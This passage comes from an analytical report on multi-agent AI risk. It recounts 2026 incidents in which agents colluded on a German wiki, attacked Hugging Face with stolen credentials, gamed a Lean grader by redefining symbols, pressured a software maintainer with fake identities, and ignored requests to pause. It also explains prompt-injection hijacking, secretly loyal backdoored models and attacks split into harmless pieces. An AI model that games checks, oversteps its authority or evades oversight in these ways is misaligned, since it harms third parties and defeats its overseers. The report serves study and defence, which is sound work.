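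Correlation also makes agents more likely to fail together. Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance each week of hijacking any given agent among the platform's seven. If the agents fail independently, 48 percent of weeks pass without a hijacking, and more than two agents are hijacked in 2.6 percent of weeks. If they are identical, 90 percent of weeks pass without a hijacking, but all seven are hijacked in the other 10 percent. Identical agents therefore have fewer weeks with a hijacking but are nearly four times as likely to exceed the Byzantine limit of two failures.

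Anderson therefore recommends that a monitor be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family. Hiring an auditor from another company doesn't ensure this, because that company may use the same model.

### How alike copies behave

Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance", meaning they often act alike where different people would not. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several in different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

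The same habit can cause damage even when agents don't plan to coordinate. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents checked for openings up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. The simultaneous defection in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma has a similar explanation, since agents gain nothing by all defecting in the same round.

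A branch name has no right answer, so these results don't give a value of ρ for missed faults. In another of Anthropic's tests, which is closer to a review, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of trials and groups of other models in only 17 to 36 percent, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Reviewers who discuss their findings can therefore still miss decisive evidence that one of them holds.

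Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. Giving agents different assignments may also make them vary more. When 45 agents searched for security flaws together and chose where to look, they found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately, each on its own section of code, found 21, and only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The comparison is uneven, since the group used about four times as much computation and found roughly half its flaws outside the code the separate agents were searching.

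Copies may not need to exchange messages to coordinate. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) cites research in which agents coordinated without a communication channel after learning that their counterparts ran on the same model, though this worked less well with more than a few agents.

### A German wiki, May to July 2026

On 24 May 2026, AI agents began posting lists of useful links on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to collusion.wiki, a reconstruction by independent researchers, the agents eventually made about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names.

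The agents were answering timed rounds of questions by searching the web. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. Many received questions that others had already answered. From 16 June they began writing to one another in large numbers, sharing answers, upcoming questions and ways around their restrictions. They made about 13,000 edits in a week. Addresses belonging to OpenAI employees first appeared in the wiki's records on 21 June, and the agents stopped the next day, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July.

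The researchers attributed the agents to OpenAI based on the agents' names, the computers they used and visits by OpenAI staff. OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" only after a Reuters story, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The Reuters story, Seetharaman and Satter's *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cited people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that some staff, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and disputed an outside expert's description of some of the activity as attempted hacking.

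The researchers could not tell whether the agents were in training or taking a test. They and OpenAI agree that the episode was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters later reported that agents had used at least ten more sites to communicate, and OpenAI replied that it had found nothing else matching that attack in severity or scale.

The wiki's records show that the agents cooperated, but not that cooperation helped them. Lütje estimates that the first report of an item typically appeared up to 3.4 hours before a later group of agents reached the same point. Yet Lütje found no robust link between coordination and progress across 510 reconstructed groups whose progress left a trace. The records don't include the correct answers or the agents' scores, so cooperation may still have improved accuracy.

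### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

OpenAI's agents had also been leaving notes for one another inside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note to 12 May, during a training run. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know how significant that activity was. Their repairs erased the board, and OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July.

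*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents behaved during ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into a program through one particular flaw. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these posted a request for help where other agents could see it, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

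By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of those involved ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They shared research, tools, stolen credentials and ways to cheat. One agent became a coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

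Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so they could run experiments for the others. One hesitated until a peer argued that the result would save hundreds. Cartel theory would not predict this, since a seller joins a price-fixing pact for its own profit. Game theorists usually assume that each copy cares only about its own score, which can lead them to underestimate how far a group of copies will cooperate.

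The copies still didn't behave as one actor. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) suggests viewing such a collective as a range of responses, since some agents gave orders, others followed them and a few refused.

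The agents also shared a false belief. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they thought OpenAI's grader would read their records and reject an answer obtained by cheating. The grader made no such check, so they could have submitted those answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool an inspection that didn't exist. Simon uses the case to separate three questions about a collective: whether it coordinates well, whether its beliefs are true, and whether it stays within its authority. These agents coordinated fairly well, but they held a false belief and exceeded their authority.

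### What peers' example did

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another objected to unauthorised harm but carried on after a peer posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concludes that agents adopted goals from one another.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

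| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Loyalty to peers was a common reason to join, but far from the main one. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Imitation could explain the increase, but the discovery also gave each agent a better reason of its own to join.

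A few agents declined to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real person through a hacked system. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did. Agents don't always stay silent about their peers, though. Some reported cheating in a Google DeepMind experiment that Clark describes in *Import AI 472*.

It is hard to tell whether contact made the agents behave worse or the board gathered agents that were already misbehaving. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's figures support his point. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

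Contact made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. One agent dropped its objection after reading "GO", which suggests that messages also changed some decisions. But neither investigation compared its agents with similar ones that had the same impossible tasks and no board, so we can't tell how much contact affected their willingness to misbehave.

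The wiki's records can't settle the question either. Lütje found that 40.2 percent of newcomers that later adopted the other agents' message format had previously requested pages that used it, compared with 31.7 percent of newcomers that didn't adopt it. Lütje first read the difference as evidence that the format spread by contact, but withdrew that interpretation because agents chose which pages to open and might have behaved alike anyway.

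Shared training may explain part of both incidents. OpenAI believes that unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams, and its monitoring showed that severe cases became more common during one training run. On the July board, two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without one copying the other. Simon cautions that shared training could explain such parallel inventions, but so could similar instructions or access to the same tools.

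The investigation had its own correlated-reviewer problem. The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception. They also didn't have time to check the classifications in the table carefully.

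Leaving safeguards out of the test probably made a large difference. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on this test.

### Mythos 5 and runs that were not separate

Two weeks later, a similar problem appeared with another developer's model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, taken in 10 of those runs between 25 and 28 July, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting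 real-world harm.

One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI had meant each run to be a separate trial, but one run could affect the next. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single line of activity by one agent. The rate of 10 runs in 122, about 8 percent, therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how often an isolated agent would misbehave.

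AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were affecting real people. Its account also leaves unclear whether the messages made later agents more willing to break rules or only saved them work.

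### Whether such groups grow more ambitious

Anderson argued in August 2026 that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three mechanisms:

- **Formation:** an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to get stuck alone and recruit others.
- **Drift:** if agents in a group sometimes pick up new goals, the ambitious ones give an agent more reason to influence its peers, so those goals may spread furthest.
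- **Selection:** when monitoring or chance shuts groups down, those with the most persistent and best-hidden goals survive.

The Hugging Face incident only partly fits the first mechanism. The agents did look for help after getting stuck, but they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, and their only goal was to pass a test. Anderson expects the link with ambition to strengthen as models improve and no longer get stuck on ordinary tasks. That is plausible, but badly designed tasks can still stop a capable agent with a modest goal.

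The evidence on drift mostly counts against Anderson. He acknowledges that the group stayed focused on its evaluation, even with more than a thousand agents and several days to develop other aims. The main coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its search there found no connection to the test. However, OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued access and credentials that might be useful to the group. They used increasingly ambitious methods to pursue much the same goal.

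As evidence of selection, Anderson cites the return of the message board after OpenAI erased the first one. But the agents that built the July board started after the wipe, so it looks more like new copies of a model reinventing the board than a group surviving. The behaviour is more likely to persist through training. Anderson notes that some OpenAI models had contact with the group during training, and that accounts of the incident will almost certainly appear in the training data for future models.

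A group with a modest goal can still do serious damage. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents from the same tests gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July. OpenAI's security team finally noticed the agents that day.

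## Agents that act for someone else

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined partly because another agent gave them an assignment. OpenAI had given those agents a test and did not want them to attack anyone. Anyone who gives an agent a task risks the agent doing something they don't want, and economists had a theory of this risk long before AI agents existed.

### The principal-agent problem

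A principal-agent problem arises when one party delegates a task to an agent but can't see everything the agent does or fully align the agent's incentives with its own. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan, 2010) divides the problem into adverse selection, where the principal can't tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one before the agreement, and agency slack, where the agent acts against the principal's wishes afterwards.

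B1's company faces both problems on the purchasing platform. It picked a model after a few trials, and it can't watch all of B1's bargaining. With a human buyer, the usual remedy is to pay for results. B1 keeps no money, so the company has to change B1's instructions or check its work instead. Payment still matters to the firms that build and run agents.

### One agent, several principals

In common agency, one agent's choice affects several principals, who usually want different things. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, call it delegated when the principals choose to share an agent, as when several manufacturers use the same broker, and intrinsic when the decision is the agent's to make anyway, as when two levels of government tax the same firm.

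In their model, each principal promises payments that depend on the result, without seeing what the agent did, and the agent cares only about the total. One principal can therefore cancel another's offer. If S1's firm promises the platform's operator 3 for every payment that P releases early, B1's company can promise 3 for every payment that P releases on the due date, and the operator again has no reason to prefer early or on-time release.

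When principals want the same thing, each would like the other to pay for it. Suppose the companies behind B1 and B2 offer the audit firm a bonus for each fraud that A catches. A catch is worth 30 to each company. Searching hard enough to catch a fraud with probability *p* costs the audit firm 50*p*². With a total bonus of *b*, the firm earns *bp* − 50*p*² on average, which is highest when *p* = *b*/100.

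If the two companies set the bonus together, they maximise (*b*/100)(60 − *b*). They offer 30, and A catches 30 percent of frauds. If each sets its own bonus, the first company maximises (*b*₁ + *b*₂)(30 − *b*₁)/100, and the second does the same with the roles reversed. Each offers 10, and A catches only 20 percent. Each company's average gain per fraud falls from 4.5 to 4.

If the companies could see how hard the firm searched, they could pay for the search directly, and the best rate for everyone would be 60 percent. Bernheim and Whinston prove that, in general, principals' failure to cooperate adds a loss exactly when hidden action would cause one even if they cooperated.

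Sharing an agent can also help rivals collude. In *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1985), competing firms choose their agents, prices and payment terms independently, yet in one equilibrium they all choose the same marketing agent and charge the cartel price. If the firms behind S1, S2 and S3 all hired one company to run their selling agents, the auditor might find no messages between the sellers because the sellers wouldn't need to send any. Prat and Rustichini study the general case of several principals and several agents, which is closer to the whole platform. They find an inefficiency that doesn't occur with a single principal or a single agent.

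Even one company may not be a single principal. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models in 5,757 trials, asking each to recommend for or against an investment by a fictional company. The facts stayed the same, and the instructions changed only in two sentences that told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The recommendations shifted with the reporting line, and further tests suggested that the models were serving the chief executive's personal incentives rather than the company's interests. If B1 reports to a purchasing manager whose bonus depends on discounts, a threat model that lists B1 as acting for its company may be too simple.

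### Chains of delegation

Agents also delegate to other agents, and each handover can lose part of the task. Suppose B1's company wants 40 pallets of steel at under 90 each, from a supplier with a current safety certificate. B1 asks a planning agent for 40 pallets at under 90. The planning agent asks a search agent for the cheapest steel in stock. The certificate requirement has been lost, although nobody lied or attacked the system. If each handover preserves a condition 95 percent of the time, the condition survives five handovers about 77 percent of the time.

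Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, compare this drift to the game of telephone. They also warn that permissions can pass down the chain even when the purpose doesn't. The search agent might inherit B1's access to the company's payment account, though it needs only a price list. Reports coming back up the chain can also be unreliable, since even an uncompromised agent may exaggerate its success to keep its work from being undone.

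### Four kinds of proxy

An agent can serve an outsider in four ways, which differ mainly in where the evidence is.

| Proxy | Example on the platform | Who knows | Who benefits | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | S1's firm pays B2's company to have B2 place sham orders that raise S1's rating | Both firms, and B2 has the plan in its instructions | S1's firm, and B2's company through the fee | Normal-looking orders, unless the observer can read B2's instructions |
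| Deceived | S2's firm asks B1, B2 and P for separate harmless facts that together reveal S1's next bid | Only S2's firm | S2's firm | Several ordinary requests to different agents |
| Hijacked | B1 reads a hidden instruction in S2's catalogue and then orders from S2 at any price | Whoever planted the text | Usually whoever planted it | A change in B1's orders, and the text itself if anyone looks for it |
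| Secretly loyal | Somebody trained the model behind A to overlook irregularities by S3 | Whoever arranged the training | S3's firm | Normal work on everyone except S3, with no suspicious instruction anywhere |

In this table, an agent "knows" something only if it is in the agent's instructions or other input. A willing proxy's principal may not know about the arrangement, because an agent can take orders from a stranger without consulting anyone.

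### Obeying strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make them misbehave. The study distinguishes an agent's owner, who sets it up and can change its permissions, from non-owners, who can only talk to it.

The agents did most of what people who weren't their owners asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. When a researcher told one agent that time was running out, it gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number that an email contained, but forwarded the whole email with the number in it. In a third case, an agent agreed to keep a non-owner's secret and wiped its owner's email set-up to protect the secret, but the email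 containing it was still on the provider's server.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and didn't estimate how common they are. The agents also refused some requests, such as one to help forge an email. Still, an attacker may not need a hidden instruction if a polite request works. For example, S2's firm could start by asking B1 how much B1's company is willing to pay.

### A harmful job in harmless pieces

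Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of deceived proxies. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them.

Human operators chose the targets. Their software used Claude to divide each attack into technical tasks, such as looking for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to other copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. The agents did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for instance to approve a break-in or decide which data to take.

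These agents acted for their users, so the hackers were their principals. The agents had false information about who the hackers were and could not see the whole plan. Anderson cites the case as a clear example of safeguards for single agents failing when applied to a group, as they did in the web-browsing tests.

Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because it went on for so long, and could investigate the pieces together because they all ran on Anthropic's service. The platform might not have that advantage. If B1, B2 and P run on models from three developers, each developer sees only one harmless question from S2's firm. The firms behind those agents could each read their own agent's complete record and find nothing wrong.

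### Planted instructions and trusted peers

A hijacked agent follows text that its principal never wrote. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) calls such an agent "honest but vulnerable" because it mistakes planted text for an instruction without intending to betray its user. In the paper's notation, the agent's action is *y* = *F*(*q*, *C*), where *q* is the user's request and *C* is material from outside, such as a web page or a tool's output. The action depends on the untrustworthy outside material as well as on the trustworthy user's request.

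According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. It cites an older test with 1,054 cases in which an agent using GPT-4 followed the planted instruction about one time in four. An agent can't avoid this danger by refusing to read outside material, because it needs that material to do its job. A buying agent, for example, has to read catalogues.

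A hijacked agent can also pass the instruction on to another agent. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested whether 18 models would install malicious software when the instruction came from different sources.

| Source of the instruction | Models that complied |
|---|---|
| A user's direct request | 17 of 18 |
| A document the agent looked up | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 |

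Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust their peers more than they trust people. The counts only weakly support this conclusion, because only one model refused the user but obeyed the other agent. Three models resisted the document but obeyed the agent. Almost all of the models, which date from July 2025, failed every version of the test, so generally weak defences explain more of the result than special trust in peers.

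More recent evidence suggests that agents defer to one another. Anderson reports that OpenAI attributes this partly to its team training, in which one agent directs another. That training is useful when the directing agent is legitimate, but it may make an agent more likely to obey a directing agent that has been hijacked.

Trust between agents can expose sensitive data even when none of them is hostile. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), one agent asks for help and another holds sensitive data. For example, a project manager's agent needs the team's total pay for a budget. The safe answer is just the total, while an overly helpful answer lists each person's name and salary. Across 1,488 exchanges in 19 scenarios, higher trust led agents to complete more tasks but also to disclose more than they needed to.

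This result comes partly from the design, since the trust setting was meant to control how strictly the second agent guarded its data and how much detail it gave. The results on defences are more informative. Disclosure fell when the researchers split a secret among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal it, and when they added a guardian agent to supervise. On the platform, B1 could hold the company's delivery needs while a separate agent held its price limit.

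### Loyalties built in during training

An agent can favour an outsider without any instruction in its prompt or in anything it reads. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) describe a model with a secret loyalty as one that covertly advances a particular party's interests while appearing to work normally. The loyalty is tied to a beneficiary, so when the model acts on it and what it does can both vary, unlike an ordinary backdoor, which links a fixed trigger, such as a code word, to a fixed response.

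Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would help one politician. The training set contained about 60,000 invented conversations, some of which trained the model to refuse when the user showed no such views or when the act would help a different politician.

In new conversations, the models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of the cases that should have triggered it. They showed it in at most 2.5 percent of cases without an extremist user and at most 1 percent of cases involving another politician. When Lamerton and Roger left out the examples of refusal, the medium-sized model helped the wrong politician 19 percent of the time, mostly when that politician was similar to the intended one. A clumsy attempt to make A favour S3 might therefore make it lenient towards other sellers too, which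 would be easier to notice.

Lamerton and Roger next tried to expose the loyalty by questioning the models, as an outside auditor would. They used five techniques and collected 30 answers for each. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured found nothing, even if they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When auditors knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 3 to 5 of 30 answers, depending on the model's size. When the planted conversations made up an eighth or less of the training data, the same questions exposed it in at most one answer.

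Even when an automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, its results for the smallest model were inconclusive. It saw loyal-looking behaviour in 40 percent of conversations with the trained version, compared with 70 percent for the untrained version.

Checking the training data worked better. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated samples for signs of trouble and could pick out planted conversations even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though less precisely than at higher concentrations. Usually only the developer can make that check, but the platform's operator has a short list of likely beneficiaries, so asking A about each of the seven principals in turn would be more promising than asking whether it has a secret loyalty.

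The tests used small, old models and a conspicuous behaviour, encouragement of political violence. They show that somebody could build such a loyalty and that questioning might miss it, but not that any model in commercial use has one. A trained habit of accepting S3's borderline invoices would probably be harder to find.

### What sponsors of rebel groups gain and lose

Governments have long faced a similar choice between acting themselves and acting through others. Of 285 rebel groups active since 1945, Salehyan counts 134 with a clear or widely accepted foreign sponsor and another 30 with an alleged one. Most sponsors supplied weapons or money, and in 20 cases they also sent troops. A sponsor avoids some of the burden of fighting but gives up some control over its foreign policy.

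In *Proxy Wars*, Berman and Lake (2019) call it "indirect control" when a sponsor uses rewards and punishments to get a proxy to act for it. Across nine case studies, they find that proxies usually comply when those rewards and punishments suit the proxy's domestic politics. If the two sides' interests differ too much, the sponsor has to act directly or accept that indirect control won't work.

Sponsors also have to give up some control to gain deniability. *Indirect Governance at War* (Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl, 2021) contrasts delegation, which gives a sponsor hands-on control over rebels, with looser "orchestration", which lets the sponsor plausibly deny involvement.

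The deniability applies to software agents better than the loss of control does. Rebel groups have their own aims and supporters, and Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* notes that they can gain or shed both quickly. A sponsor that runs its own software agent can read the agent's records, rewrite its instructions or switch it off, and the agent has no supporters to satisfy. GTG-1002's operators made the main decisions themselves but still had a form of agency slack. Although Claude had no rival aim, it exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check the results.

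A sponsor has much less control over an agent that somebody else runs. If S2's firm hijacks B1 through a catalogue, it can't read B1's records or easily correct a mistake, and B1's company can end the arrangement with a software update. S3's firm could take B1 over the same way, by planting its own text. A secret loyalty trained into an agent lasts longer but is hard to adjust afterward. Lamerton and Roger's models failed to act on theirs about 30 percent of the time.

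Some trade-off between control and deniability therefore remains. To keep close control, GTG-1002 needed accounts, instructions and repeated approvals, all of which left records with Anthropic. Someone who hides a sentence in a catalogue leaves far fewer traces but also has far less control.

### From the agent to the party behind it

Salehyan criticises researchers for relying on a data set that counts only direct confrontations between states. When he wrote, the data set listed none between Iran and Israel, although Iran was supporting Hamas and Hezbollah. A log of agents' actions has the same gap, because it can establish that B1 placed an order without showing whose purpose the order served.

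To find that out, an investigator has to trace the action to an account, the account to whoever was using it, and the agent's behaviour to an instruction and its author. Any of these steps can fail, and the last is impossible when the agent has a secret loyalty, because there is no instruction to trace. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an organisation's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Anyone who relied on the key alone would have blamed the organisation it was stolen from. A displayed name can mislead an agent in the same way, so Shapira and colleagues distinguish displayed identity from verified authority.

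An attack's sophistication used to help identify who was behind it, because only well-funded groups could run large, complex operations. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen GTG-1002's way of working among every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and no longer considered sophistication a reliable sign of who was responsible. Useful work doesn't prove good intentions either. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that it had also broken into and extorted.

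Anthropic has "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Express Tribune reports that several analysts want Anthropic to release the technical evidence so that others can check the attribution. Anthropic may well be right, since it can see account records that outsiders can't. But the detailed public description of what the agents did is much stronger evidence of how the group operated than of who sponsored it.

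An operator that asks who benefits can also blame the wrong party. Suppose it finds a hidden instruction in B1's input that favours S2. Before finding it, the operator thought S2's firm was five times as likely as a rival to plant such text. S2's firm would hide the text well, so an inspection would find it one time in ten. A rival trying to get S2 banned would want the operator to find the text, and an inspection would do so nine times in ten. The odds that S2's firm planted the text are then 5 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.9, or 5 to 9. The chance that a rival planted it is 64 percent, and banning S2 would give that rival what it wanted.

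## How and why agents change sides

Agents change sides, so an operator who correctly works out whose purpose an agent serves today may be wrong tomorrow. A switch on the purchasing platform can have four causes: a better offer, the example of other agents, new instructions from the agent's principal, or takeover by an attacker.

| Cause | Example on the platform | What changed | What could reverse it |
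|---|---|---|---|
| Better offer | S1 drops its pact with S2 because S3 offers it a larger share of the hospital's contract | What S1 gains from each alliance | A counter-offer, or a penalty for the new pact |
| Others' example | S1 sees S2 and S3 send false invoices and pay no penalty, and does the same | What S1 treats as allowed, or knows how to do | Visible enforcement |
| New instructions | B1's company signs an exclusive contract with S2's firm, and B1 stops dealing with S1 | What B1's principal wants | A new decision by B1's company |
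| Takeover | B1 reads a planted instruction in S2's catalogue and orders from S2 at any price | Whose text B1 follows | A clean copy of B1 and a clean catalogue |

The right response depends on the cause. Restoring B1 from a clean copy undoes a takeover, at least until B1 reads the catalogue again, but does nothing about an offer that is still open. If B1's own company ordered the change, restoring B1 would be a mistake, because B1 is as loyal to the company as before, even though S1 has lost a customer. S1 may be unable to tell these cases apart, because it sees only that B1 has stopped ordering.

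### Attacks that move from agent to agent

The platform can tolerate two faulty agents out of seven, but that limit counts every agent that is ever faulty. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) studies an adversary that spreads through a network like a computer virus, infecting machines at the same rate as the defenders find and clean them. Only a fixed fraction of the machines is infected at any moment, though every machine may be infected at some time. The paper shows that the network can still compute reliably, but with a good deal of extra work.

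Suppose an attacker takes over one more of the platform's agents each day. If nobody restores any of them, three are corrupted on the third day and the guarantee fails. If the operator restores each agent within two days, no more than two are corrupted at once, and the platform can run indefinitely, even though the attacker may have controlled all seven agents by the end of the week. In general, if the attacker corrupts *a* agents each day and each stays corrupted for *d* days, about *a* × *d* are corrupted at once, and that number must stay within the limit. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited* (Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, 2013) describes the limit the same way, as a rate of corruption relative to a rate of "rebooting".

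If the operator does not know which agents the attacker holds, it can restore all seven in rotation. It has to restore each one every two days, which means restoring four a day. With three a day, some agents would wait three days, long enough for the attacker to hold three at once.

Restoring an agent's software isn't enough if the attacker keeps what it copied. In the sealed-bid protocol described earlier, each bid is split into seven shares, and any three reveal it. An attacker that takes over a new agent each day has three shares by the third day, even if it never controls more than two agents at a time. The agents can prevent this by regularly replacing their shares with new ones for the same bid, which can't be combined with the old ones. Baron and colleagues note that this takes a lot of resources. Passwords and payment keys must also be replaced, because an attacker that copied B1's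 password can still use it after B1's software is restored.

The model's weak point is its assumption that detection keeps pace with infection, which Ostrovsky and Yung considered reasonable in practice. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's security team noticed the agents only 11 days after their first request for help. The mathematics is also a concern. Secure computation is possible with full guarantees when fewer than a third of a fixed set of parties are corrupt, but David, Konring and colleagues (2023) say that the results are less clear when the adversary can move.

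In the model, also, only the attacker causes agents to change sides. But if S1 starts sending false invoices because S2 got away with it, cleaning S2 afterwards will not affect S1.

### How one switch can set off the next

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this kind of spread in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

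Suppose ten selling agents will each send false invoices once they have seen a certain number of the others do it, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The agent with threshold 0 cheats first. Its example is enough for the agent with threshold 1, their two examples are enough for the next, and eventually all ten are cheating. If the second agent's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the average threshold would barely rise, from 4.5 to 4.6, but only the first agent would cheat, because every other agent would need at least two examples and see only one.

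Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give the general condition in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. A cascade reaches all *n* members only if, for every number *L* from 0 to *n* − 1, more than *L* members have a threshold of *L* or less. The second group fails this condition at *L* = 1 because only one agent has a threshold of 1 or less.

The number of agents that cheat is a poor guide to how willing the agents are to cheat. Ten agents that would each cheat after seeing one other agent do it will all stay honest if none of them goes first. An operator who saw no cheating among them might conclude that they were trustworthy, and then admit an eleventh agent whose cheating leads the other ten to cheat.

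These results assume that an agent always acts when the count reaches its threshold and never before. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this rule with a probability. If *T* is an agent's threshold and *L* is the level of participation, both as percentages of the group, the agent acts with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where a larger *m* means less randomness. They used values such as *m* = 0.2. In the stalled group, one agent in ten is cheating (*L* = 10) and two agents are waiting for a second example (*T* = 20). Each of those two has a 12 percent chance of joining early in any round, so there is better than a one-in-five chance that at least one does.

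Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness of this kind made groups more predictable, because small gaps in the thresholds no longer decided the outcome. The randomness could also start cascades in groups where nobody was willing to go first. Language models often respond differently to the same input, so one agent that needs to see one more agent switch is unlikely to stop a cascade for long.

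### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

In September 2026, six researchers at Google DeepMind published a case study of cheating that spread through a group of agents. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they had set out to study collaboration. They asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

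The agents had a public board, direct messages and a shared library that automatically published every proof the grader accepted. They were told not to try to get around the checking, and that any work that did so would be rejected without credit. Only the grader enforced this rule.

The agents solved 37 of the problems properly in just under an hour. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck, looked for weaknesses in the grader, and found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture to make it trivially true. The grader did not detect the change because the text of the conjecture stayed the same. Similarly, a student could "prove" that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes by redefining "prime" to mean "whole number".

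The library published the false proofs alongside the real ones. Agents that were looking there for good techniques worked out the trick and copied it into their own notes. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The Next Web reports that the agents divided into four groups:

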